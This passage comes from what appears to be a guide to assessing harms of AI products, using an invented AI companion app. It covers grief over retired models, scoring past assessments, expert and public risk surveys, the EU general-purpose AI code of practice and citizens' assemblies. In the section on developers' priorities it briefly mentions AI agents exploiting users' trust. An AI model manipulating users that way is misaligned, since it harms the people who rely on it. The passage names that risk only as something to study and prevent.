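One of these harms, grief after a company withdraws or changes an AI companion or chatbot, matters directly to the companion's maker. About 8,500 posts expressed such grief. They surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The reaction showed up within days. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this harm in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. But the specialists who reviewed the AI toy did foresee it, so a general taxonomy may just be too broad to include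 it.

The posts can't show how common any harm is. Reddit's users are more likely than the general public to be young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues also chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportions of posts about AI harm, and left out comments and posts of under 50 words. Over 70% of the selected posts described harm to the writer, so people like the daughter whose father uses the companion are probably underrepresented. Someone deeply attached to a companion may also see no harm to complain about.

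In a check of 50 posts that the language model had selected, 30% weren't about AI harm. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts were off topic, although later steps may have filtered some out. The reported accuracy also implies that one of 50 rejected posts should have been included. One post is too few for a good estimate, but with about five million rejected posts, the model could have missed tens of thousands.

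Rare harms can also disappear from the list. The final step used only the 20,000 most common of about 43,000 merged concepts, and some topics had too few posts to get a subcategory. This makes sense when listing frequent complaints, but not when looking for rare, severe harms.

The companion's maker could search for posts about its product and similar ones, and read unusual posts as well as common complaints. It would then have to check whether each reported harm is real and how many users it affects, for example by surveying a random sample of current and former users.

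### Scoring a past assessment

A company can learn how good its assessments are by scoring an old one against the harms that followed. The companion's maker might do this two years after launch, using the register as it stood before launch. Someone who didn't write the register should list the harms that have occurred since, drawing on complaints, incident databases, online posts and interviews with users and their relatives. Several sources are needed because news reports alone would miss slow harms, and the assessment would get no credit for foreseeing them. Three scores would be useful.

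The first is the share of harms foreseen. If the reviewer documents 12 harms and the register had listed 9 of them, the score is 75%. The reviewer needs a strict rule for what counts. Rao and colleagues give the example of a developer who warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces". That warning could cover almost any harm from fake videos, but it wouldn't help anyone prevent a particular scam. A reasonable rule is to count an entry only if it identified who would be hurt and how.

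The second score is the number of false alarms. If the register listed 20 risks and nine came true, the other 11 aren't all false alarms. The company may have prevented some, and others may depend on a feature it never released or need more time to appear. Suppose that leaves four risks that could have occurred by now but didn't. Even these may not be mistakes, because a risk with a 10% likelihood usually doesn't come true. But if a company rates 30 unrelated risks at 10% and none of them happens, its ratings were probably too high, since there would be only about a 4% chance of that if they were right.

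The third score is warning time, the time between when the assessment first listed a harm and when someone first documented it. Eight months' warning is enough if the company can fix the problem in two, but not if it needs a year to recruit and train a support team. If the company adds a harm to the register only after the first complaint, the warning time is zero.

Part of the companion's review might look like this (the entries are invented):

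| Harm | First listed | First documented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users withdraw from their friends | December 2026 | August 2027 | Foreseen, with eight months' warning |
| Users grieve when a new model changes the companion's personality | Not listed beforehand | March 2027 | Missed |
| The app reveals a relative's diagnosis | December 2026 | No case found | Not a false alarm, because the company deleted such details after each conversation |
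| Users run up debts through the app's small purchases | December 2026 | No case found after 18 months of purchases | Probably a false alarm |

The company should report the scores together, because an assessor can easily improve one at the expense of another. Listing 500 harms will capture most of what happens but raise hundreds of false alarms, while listing only the five most obvious risks will raise few false alarms but miss a great deal. A missed harm lowers the old assessment's score and may also be a reason to carry out a new assessment.

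Hindsight can distort all three scores. Once a harm has happened, a vague entry in the register can look like a clear prediction, and a harm that nobody could have foreseen can look obvious. The company can reduce this problem by having two people match the entries separately, and by scoring a comparison list, such as the risks that a rival had already published for a similar product. If the company foresaw 75% of the harms but the rival's list included 70%, the company's own search added little.

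The original register should also record who noticed each harm before any discussion. After several products, the company could calculate how often its experts and affected people had noticed the harms that later occurred. It could then replace the invented 0.02 and 0.25 in the mixed-panel example with its own figures and use them to decide how many affected people to invite next time.

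## Rating harms when participants disagree

The companion's maker may by now have 150 harms on its list, which is too many to act on, so someone has to cut the list to the 10 or 20 that will shape the launch. People who agree that a harm is possible may still disagree about how likely or how bad it is, and common ways of scoring harms can hide that disagreement.

### From a long list to a short one

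Before anyone votes, the assessors should merge entries that describe the same harm. Otherwise, a harm listed under three names may get four votes under each and rank below a lesser harm with six. They should also keep the original wording under each merged entry, since a vivid complaint is often easier to act on than a summary of it.

They then check whether the product could plausibly cause each harm. They can use a bow-tie analysis, as Lee, He and colleagues (2026) did in interviews with software developers for *The Perils of Agency*. The assessor writes the risk in the middle of a page, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds measures that would block the causes or soften the consequences. For the companion, the risk might be that a user follows wrong advice about medication. One cause is that the model guesses a dose, and one consequence is an overdose. The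 company could stop the app from giving doses and have it show an emergency number when a user mentions taking too many pills.

If nobody can explain how the product would cause a harm, the assessors should keep the entry on the separate list for disputed harms.

Participants then rate the likelihood and severity of each harm. A likelihood rating needs to specify whom it applies to and over what period. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 each year is rare for any one user, but a company with 500,000 users should expect about 50 cases a year. Two raters who agree on these figures could still give different scores if one is thinking about a single user and the other about the company.

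Finally, the assessors record who would bear each harm and who benefits from the feature that causes it, since these are often different people. For example, the user benefits from the companion's memory, but the user's sister, whose diagnosis it stores, bears part of the risk of exposure.

### What a single score can hide

Suppose five users and five relatives of users rate the severity of two harms from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The ratings are invented.

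| Harm | Each user's rating | Each relative's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companion gives out-of-date information | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| The companion stores what users say about relatives | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |

The two harms have the same average rating, but everyone agrees about the first and the panel is split over the second. The average also depends on whom the company invited. With eight users and two relatives, the second harm's average falls to 1.8. The median, the middle rating, falls to 1, so it doesn't reflect the relatives' ratings at all. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) similarly argues that population-wide averages in surveys about AI can't reveal groups whose concerns follow different patterns.

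Averages of probabilities have the same weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Either number alone would give readers a poor idea of what the researchers thought.

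Many risk registers also multiply a likelihood score by a severity score. These scores are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distance between levels. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Here is an invented example:

| | Billing errors | Thieves publish every stored conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score × severity score | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
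| Chance in a year | 90% | 1% |
| Loss if it happens | $100,000 | $500 million |
| Expected loss | $90,000 | $5 million |

The billing errors get twice the score, although the theft has more than 50 times the expected loss. Using estimated probabilities and losses instead of scores is better, but only if the estimates are accurate. If the chance of theft were one in 10,000, its expected loss would be $50,000, which is less than the expected loss from the billing errors. Few people can tell a chance of 1% from one of 0.01%. A sensible safeguard is to put every harm with the highest severity on the short list, whatever its likelihood score, unless someone can show that the product couldn't cause it.

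### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, people rate the same items several times without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons behind them, and people can then change their ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor or one's manager. The reasons can also clear up misunderstandings, such as the one about rare harms and large numbers of users.

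Repeated rounds can also produce agreement because people who are tired or unsure move towards the majority view. The companion's assessors should therefore keep the first-round ratings and ask anyone who makes a large change to explain it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent example. The study recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed its three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to cyberattacks. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, which let them express doubt instead of picking one level.

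The highest level of harm, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Under "business as usual", where governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. When the experts assumed that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

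The study's definition of catastrophe covers very different events. Taken literally, it equates one death with $100,000, while US agencies value preventing a death in the millions. The $100 billion threshold may also be easier to reach than it sounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. An expert who blamed AI for much of this crime and added up the yearly losses could therefore predict a catastrophe without expecting any single disaster.

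Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their panel. They chose specialists in AI risk, who have no record of accurate forecasting, and some had put themselves forward. People worried about AI are probably more likely to work on its risks and to answer a survey about them. Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, which they may take more seriously than other people do. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with new measures.

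The 18 figures can't be added together or treated as the chances of separate events, because one event could fall under several headings. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon would fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". The order of the top five risks means little, since their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49. The published figures are means, so a minority with very high estimates may have raised them. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were.

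For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and a 25% chance by 2031. If the 25% is conditional on the event happening at some point, as the institute's wording suggests, the overall chance by 2031 is only about 16% (0.62 × 0.25). The Delphi study's specialists gave single risks higher probabilities than this over a similar period, even though the study's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The study's broader definition and its use of means explain some of the gap, but the specialists' figures still look high. They are better evidence that informed people take many of these risks seriously than that any one risk has a 21% chance of ending in catastrophe.

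For the companion's maker, the most relevant result is the rating of overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI. It came eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns, but 20th by average severity. This could be because only those with relevant expertise rated severity. Another possible reason is that none of the severity scale's ten kinds of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy, covered loneliness or lost friendships. An expert who thought that millions of people would drift away from their families had nowhere obvious to record it. A company that copied this scale would probably rank its product's main risk lower too.

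### Whether the public or experts see more risk

In surveys, the public is often more worried about AI than AI experts are. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* is based on surveys of over 5,000 American adults and over 1,000 experts who had published on AI. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 51% of the adults and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI. Only 17% of the adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. But the two groups had similar views on some topics, including bias, misinformation and regulation.

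These questions measure general attitudes, whereas *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) asked about specific developments, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. In the survey, 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rated a random 15 of 71 statements. They rated how likely each development was within ten years, how risky and how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. Experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single statement.

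The two groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. In their overall judgments, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and experts gave it about a third as much. Suppose a member of the public and an expert agree about the companion's effects, both rating it +1 for benefit and +2.5 for risk on a scale where 0 is neutral. With the public's weights, the overall judgment is slightly negative (1 − 2.5/2 = −0.25), while with the experts' weights it is slightly positive (1 − 2.5/3 ≈ +0.17).

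Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public gave the lowest estimate for the event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public put its chance by 2050 at 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. So ordinary people do not always exaggerate the dangers of AI. Someone can dislike what AI is doing to their job or their children's homework and still think a deadly accident unlikely, and experts can expect one despite being excited about AI.

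The answer also depends on which experts a survey includes. Pew surveyed people who publish on AI, while most participants in the Delphi study worked on AI's risks. An assessor who wants "the expert view" of the companion could get a reassuring or an alarming answer by choosing whom to ask.

### What developers put first

The people who build a product usually rate its risks too, and their work affects what they notice. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Each developer first said which risks were relevant to their product. The researchers then picked five of those risks at random, and the developer ranked them and explained the order.

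| Reason for putting a risk first | Developers who gave it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| It would make the agent do its task badly | 14 |
| It would put users off | 13 |
| It would cause serious failures in live use | 12 |
| It would break the law or regulations | 11 |
| It mattered to clients or current business goals | 9 |

Harms less directly tied to the product, such as lost jobs, got little attention. One developer gave low priority to the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". For an AI companion, that risk should be among the highest priorities from the start.

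Fourteen developers worried that an agent might leak personal information or company secrets, so Lee and colleagues are only partly right to include privacy among the neglected risks. The developers seem to have treated privacy mainly as a security problem for the company and its clients, and to have thought less about how much an agent should know about anyone.

The developers all worked for one company and had dealt with such risks before, so developers elsewhere may give these risks even less attention. The method also favoured risks close to the product, because participants could rank only the risks they had first called relevant to it. Still, most of these reasons are sensible for a developer. The companion's maker should ask its developers how the app might fail and how hard each failure would be to fix, but it shouldn't leave them to decide alone which harms matter most.

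### Disagreements about facts and about values

When ratings differ widely, the assessors need to find out why. One way is to ask participants to suppose that the disputed fact is settled. For example, the assessors could ask the users and relatives who disagree about the companion's memory, "Suppose we knew that nobody but the user would ever see what the app stores. Would you still object?" If a relative says no, she disagrees with the users about the facts, specifically how likely a leak is. If she still objects, she thinks it is wrong to store her secrets without asking her, so better security won't change her mind.

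Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction in their results. They consider disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk largely factual, and disagreement about who is responsible for it largely a matter of values. Some disagreements involve both facts and values. Whether a widower who prefers his companion to his neighbours has been harmed depends on how he will feel in two years and on what makes a good life.

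| Disagreement about the companion | Mainly about | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Will many users see less of their friends? | Facts | Measure it among the first few thousand users |
| Will the supplier's next model give safer medical advice? | Facts | Collect forecasts with a date and score them later |
| May the app store a relative's secrets without asking? | Values | Report who disagrees and why; a named manager decides |
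| Is some dependence acceptable if users are happier? | Values | The same |

Factual disagreements call for evidence, or for forecasts where there is no evidence yet. Sometimes people only need to share what they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, so some may disagree because they have never heard the other side's arguments. Another approach is adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views investigate their disagreement together. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century.

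Participants won't have time to resolve some factual disagreements. In the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. When a disagreement remains, the companion's assessors should give the manager both estimates, not their average, and check whether the difference would change the decision. If the company would cap session length whether 2% or 10% of users became dependent, it doesn't need to settle the disagreement before launch.

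More evidence won't settle a disagreement about values. Two people could agree on how companies train AI on public data and what this earns, and still disagree about whether it is fair to do so without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI this way. Of 76 AI practitioners, 31% were in favour and 64% against, while 4% of 212 members of the public were in favour and 90% against. They recruited people through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold more widely.

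When groups disagree like this, the assessors should report how each group split and the best reasons it gave. A named person with the authority to change the product should then decide and explain the decision in writing. An average would hide that the company had made a choice. If the relatives rate the memory feature 5 and the users rate it 1, people who see "3, moderate" in the register will think the panel was mildly worried, although nobody on it was.

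Experts' conclusions can also contain value judgments. Saeri and colleagues say that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk management frameworks. Evidence could correct the 10% estimate, but how much risk to tolerate is a choice, and expertise in AI doesn't entitle anyone to make it for everyone else.

### Giving more weight to those who bear the harm

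Some people would give more weight to the ratings of those who would suffer a harm, because it is easy to accept a risk that will fall on somebody else. In the Delphi study, experts judged users and other affected people highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but only minimally or moderately responsible for dealing with most of them. They gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, but a developer that slows down to make its product safer may lose customers to a rival. Giving extra weight to affected people's ratings would partly make up for this. Affected people may also be better judges of severity, as with the stereotypes that sounded worse to the people they targeted.

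However, suffering a harm doesn't make someone good at estimating its likelihood. A woman whose conversations have leaked knows what that is like, but not how often the companion's servers will be hacked. The affected people who volunteer for a panel may also be unusually worried. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median audience member put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60% before the event, about ten times the median in a separate survey of researchers. The two surveys differed in wording and date, which may explain some of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject.

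It is also hard to say who counts as affected. A lonely man who would lose his companion if relatives blocked the memory feature has a lot at stake too. There is no obvious rule for how large the weight should be, either. On the panel, eight users rate the memory feature 1 and two relatives rate it 5. If the company acts on any harm that averages at least 2.5, counting each relative's rating double gives an average of 2.3, and the company does nothing. Counting it three times gives 2.7, and the company acts. Whoever picks the weight therefore in effect makes the decision, and most readers of the register would never notice.

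There is a strong case for listening more to the people who would bear a harm, but giving their ratings extra weight in a formula is a poor way to do it. The company could instead report their severity ratings separately and take likelihood estimates from whoever has the best evidence. It could also adopt a rule that if most of the people who would bear a harm rate it 4 or 5, the harm goes on the short list and the manager must answer them in writing before launch. Under this rule, the two relatives couldn't veto the memory feature, but the manager would have to answer them even if the eight contented users rated the harm low.

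## Balancing breadth of participation against speed and rigour

Finding relatives, running separate panels and answering their objections in writing all take time, and the companion's maker may already have announced a launch date. Its managers might say that they would like to consult more people but can't. That complaint can confuse three separate choices: whether to involve more people or finish sooner, whether to involve more people or spend longer with each, and whether to show participants everything or keep some information secret. Separating them is useful because extra interviewers may speed up an assessment but won't help a participant who isn't allowed to see the security tests.

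### More people, more time and more depth

Talking to more people needn't take much longer, because interviews can run at the same time. Four interviewers can hold 12 one-hour calls in a day. Finding the 12 people may take weeks, and so may deciding how to act on what they said. A company in a hurry should start recruiting before it has finished writing its questions.

The choice between more people and more time with each person remains even when there is no deadline. Suppose the company can pay for 120 hours of participants' time, and that one user in 100 depends heavily on the companion and is ashamed of it. Such a user has a 10% chance of mentioning the problem in a one-hour session and an 80% chance over ten hours, after coming to trust the interviewer. (All these numbers are invented.)

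| Use of participants' time | Chance that someone mentions the problem |
|---|---|
| 120 random users, one hour each | 1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11% |
| 12 random users, ten hours each | 1 − 0.992¹² ≈ 9% |
| 3 dependent users from a support group, ten hours each | 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99% |

For a rare harm like this, recruiting people because they are exposed to it matters far more than choosing between breadth and depth. 120 short conversations would work very well for common annoyances.

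### When a quick panel beats a slow process

An assessment is useful only from the day it is finished until the product or its use changes too much. Suppose a two-week panel would find 60% of the relevant harms and a four-month process would find 85%. The average coverage over the whole period is

coverage × (months valid − months taken) ÷ months valid

If a new model will make the assessment obsolete in six months, the company can use the quick panel's results for 5.5 of those months and the slow process's results for two. Average coverage over the six months is then 60% × 5.5 ÷ 6 = 55% for the quick panel and 85% × 2 ÷ 6 = 28% for the slow process. If the company starts both on the same day, it has 60% coverage for three and a half months and 85% for the last two, which averages 63% over the six months.

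| | Valid for 6 months | Valid for 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Quick panel alone | 55% | 59% |
| Slow process alone | 28% | 71% |
| Quick panel, followed by the slow process's results | 63% | 80% |

With these numbers, the slow process does better than the quick panel if the assessment stays valid for more than about 12 months. Doing both gives the best coverage in either case but costs the most.

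The inputs are invented, and an assessor can estimate some of them better than others. The company can use its calendar and past projects to judge how long each process will take. It can use the supplier's contract and past releases to roughly guess how long the assessment will stay valid. It can't know either coverage figure directly.

The choice between the two processes depends only on the ratio of their coverage, so a company doesn't need to know the true total number of harms. Suppose it has once run both on a similar product, and the quick panel found 24 valid harms and the slow process 34. The ratio is 24 to 34, the same as 60% to 85%. If the slow process had found only 30, it would need to stay valid for 18 months before it beat the quick panel.

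The calculation also assumes that people use the product from the first day. That is true when a supplier changes the model behind a companion already on sale. Before launch, the company can wait. It then loses income for the four months, and future users go without whatever good the app would have done them, but nobody uses an unassessed product. Assessments also don't usually become worthless all at once. A warning about insecure storage will still apply after the model changes, so the slow process is somewhat better than it looks in the table.

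### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to how makers of such models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, initially leaned towards drafting it in private. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that the office opened the process after public and political pressure.

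Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By the European Commission's count, over 1,400 participants were involved, and the experts drew on more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Many of the dates below come from the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page and CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

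| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites people to take part |
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people join the first online plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with comments due by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the code |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |
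| 2 August 2025 | The Act's rules for these models take effect |

The experts finished about ten weeks late, leaving model makers 23 days to study the final text before the rules applied, though the Commission put off fines for another year. Part of the delay came from consultation. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reports that the third draft slipped from February because the chairs wanted it to reflect the feedback and be legally robust. If each of the 1,600 submissions took half an hour to read, reading them all would have taken 800 hours, and the experts then had to reconcile contradictory comments.

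Most participants had little chance to speak. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, there were four working groups of about 300 people, and only ten preselected members could speak at each meeting. The others could answer polls, type questions or fill in a questionnaire. There were 18 working group meetings and plenaries, according to the AI Office's closing message, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. With ten speakers at each, over 1,000 people would have had 180 turns to speak. Participants made, on average, little more than one written submission each over three drafts.

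Model makers got more access than other participants in drafting the EU AI Code of Practice. The AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to them. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages". CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports their finding that other participants could often respond only with emojis on an online platform. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of drafting.

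These critics wanted a stricter code, but the Commission itself confirmed that the companies had separate workshops. After the last round of drafting had begun, it announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry (firms that build on other firms' models).

The AI Office had reason to spend more time with the companies, because they know which tests are practical and a voluntary code achieves little if none of them sign it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused. But that doesn't explain why groups speaking for affected people couldn't have had similar workshops from the start. A few dozen well-chosen representatives with real speaking time would probably have added more than another few hundred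 people answering polls.

Participation may have changed the text of the EU's AI code of practice. The second draft was twice as long as the first, the third had 18 commitments, and the final code has 12. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the final version reflects most of the organisation's recommendations. This doesn't prove that the recommendations caused the changes, since companies or officials may have wanted the same ones. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, report that the first three drafts failed to satisfy stakeholders and that the fourth met mixed reactions.

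The tight schedule also narrowed participation, despite the large number of participants. MediaLaws points out that short deadlines favour organisations with staff to spare over, for example, disabled people and single mothers. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some people who praised the process as inclusive found its speed and technical demands a barrier. An organiser who can't extend a deadline could pay smaller groups for their time or give them a technical adviser.

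### Forty citizens for four days

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose a small group of people, partly by lot, and give them several days to learn about a subject and make proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025.

The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers then selected 40 for the assembly by a draw weighted to match the population on age, sex, education and political views. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the 177 volunteers, but 38% of the assembly. The draw therefore corrected for some of the self-selection, but it couldn't bring in people who had ignored the letter.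 The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who knew little about AI.

Participants spent much of the first weekend questioning experts and politicians. They then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, by the organisers' count, including a federal AI office, a label for human-made work and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted to limit dependency on AI and to fund local sports, theatre and other activities that bring people together. The companion's maker could take this as a sign that dependence worries ordinary citizens, but could not learn from the proposals which feature to change.

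The organisers' report, published three months later, doesn't describe any change in policy. It lists the assembly's funders but not its cost. The participants alone gave a total of 160 days. In spring 2026, an Edinburgh event brought together 99 people for a single day, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. It involved over twice as many people as the Swiss assembly but about 60% as many participant-days. Nobody has compared the two groups' proposals, so it is hard to say what the Swiss participants gained from the extra days.

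The Swiss participants viewed AI more favourably after the event than before it. They may simply have learned more about it, but an AI research centre organised the event, and one of its professors gave talks on both of the first two days. Participants still rated the centre's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. A company that ran an assembly about its own product would find it harder to convince participants that it hadn't steered them.

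Assemblies are better suited to debating values than to finding harms. Forty randomly chosen adults could thoughtfully debate whether an app should be allowed to store a relative's secrets. But a random sample that small would probably include nobody who had experienced a rare harm.

It also helps to connect participation to a particular decision. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed a way to do this in *Algorithmic impact assessment*, a case study in healthcare. Developers seeking access to medical images held by the National Health Service would write down the possible effects of their project and discuss them with patients and members of the public. A committee would then decide whether to grant access. This process was only a proposal, so it provides no evidence about how many harms patients would find. But the committee could refuse access after hearing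 participants' concerns, whereas the Swiss assembly relied on politicians choosing to read its report.

### Whether wider participation lowers quality

Some experts fear that participation makes decisions more popular but technically worse. Environmental planners have studied this longer than AI researchers have. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle 2000; also published as a journal article of the same name in 2002) reviewed 239 American cases, most of them about a particular place, such as a polluted site or a park.

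Beierle could score the quality of the outcome in 172 cases and rated it high in about two-thirds of them. In Fernald, Ohio, for example, the US Department of Energy credited a citizens' group with a plan that saved over $2 billion in cleaning up a nuclear weapons site. The share rated high was 81% for negotiations and mediations, where participants made binding agreements, and about half for public meetings.

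These figures don't show that participation caused better decisions, because Beierle had no comparison group of similar decisions made without participation. A case could score high because participants thought the decision had improved, or because they added some information. Beierle also points out that consensus-based processes tend to be longer and better funded and to attract more committed people. A later study of transport planning, summarised in The Living Library's *New Research Suggests Collaborative Approaches Produce Better Plans*, found no improvement in outcomes when groups made all or most of their decisions by consensus.

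The participants were often better informed than typical members of the public. In about 40% of the cases with data, most of them had significant technical knowledge, and in another 45% some did. In two-thirds of cases, participants also had good access to outside information and expertise. The review therefore supports involving people who are well informed or well advised, but it is much weaker evidence for asking a dozen people without that knowledge or support to comment on a 60-page security report.

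Evidence on the effect of broad participation alone is mixed. Samuel Brody's 2003 study of local environmental plans found that broad representation by itself didn't produce stronger plans. But a study of 60 planning processes in Florida and Washington, quoted in Goodspeed Update's *Report Finds Public Participation Improves Policy*, concluded that "with greater stakeholder involvement, comprehensive plans are stronger". The findings may differ because of what people did once they were invited, since people can attend without contributing.

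The largest overview is the National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), which concludes that participation improves decisions when agencies do it well. Its chapter *The Effects of Public Participation* adds that a participatory process can turn out worse than a less participatory one would have. The council found that processes that did well on legitimacy usually did well on quality too, so it saw no support for a necessary trade-off between them. It also warns that researchers who study participation may be biased in its favour, and that many of the measures are participants' own opinions.

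Evidence from environmental decision-making supports depth of participation more consistently than breadth. In a review of 25 studies of the US Forest Service, 12 linked success to a thorough and sustained process and none found the opposite. Ten studies were favourable to broad participation and six were unfavourable. At eight nuclear clean-up sites, the two advisory boards that met for two days every other month had the best ratings. Boards with the same committees that met for three or four hours a month were rated only slightly better than "medium".

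However, depth can look better than it is if organisers achieve it by excluding people. The council cites a later version of Beierle's work, which found that intensive processes sometimes reached consensus by "leaving out participants or ignoring issues". For example, if the companion's maker invited only users, it could get quick agreement on the memory feature, but the relatives would object after launch.

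Public approval is not a good test of quality. In an experiment the council describes, 378 people read the same facts about a nuclear generator on a spacecraft. Those told the public had helped make the decision supported it more. Simply announcing participation can therefore make a decision more popular, which is one reason companies may be tempted to consult for show.

None of this evidence measures what is lost by moving faster. Beierle assessed the cost-effectiveness of the decisions but not the expense of reaching them, and the council mainly compared quality, legitimacy and people's capacity to take part. Many of these cases also concerned places that would still exist in ten years. The results are a good reason to give participants time and technical help, but the companion's maker can't use them to decide whether another month of consultation is worthwhile.

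### Openness and secrets

Adding participants makes it harder to keep a secret. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people and 63% with 100. This matters if the document explains how to steal every stored conversation or lists questions that make an AI companion describe ways to commit suicide.

Participants can often discuss a harm without knowing how to cause it. The company could tell its panel that a moderately skilled thief could copy all stored conversations within a few hours. A widower could then explain how publication would affect him, and a helpline manager could estimate how many extra calls to expect. Two or three outside security specialists, working under a confidentiality agreement, would see the method and check that the company has described the danger honestly. The same division works for more dangerous subjects,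 where a district nurse, for example, can help plan the response to a poisoning without being told how to make the poison.

Companies also keep information secret because it is embarrassing or commercially valuable. The assessors should ask whether publishing each item would help someone do harm. If publication would only reveal that an AI companion's age check fails half the time, parents on the panel need to know. For everything withheld, the company should record the general subject, the reason, who made the decision and when it will be reviewed. An outsider with no stake in the launch should be able to see the full material.

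Secrecy can help people speak freely, too. The European Commission held its first workshop with model makers under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Other participants received high-level minutes. A company may admit a weakness in such a meeting that it would never put in writing. But others can't tell who asked for a rule to be weakened. Minutes could at least list each requested change and the argument for it, without naming the speaker.

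For the companion app, the participants may be the people who most need confidentiality. A woman who describes her dependence on the app shouldn't be recognisable to her sister in the published assessment. She should be able to read the passage about her before publication and withdraw it.

### A staged procedure

The companion's maker can combine a quick panel with a slower process, and let each stage decide only what its evidence can support.

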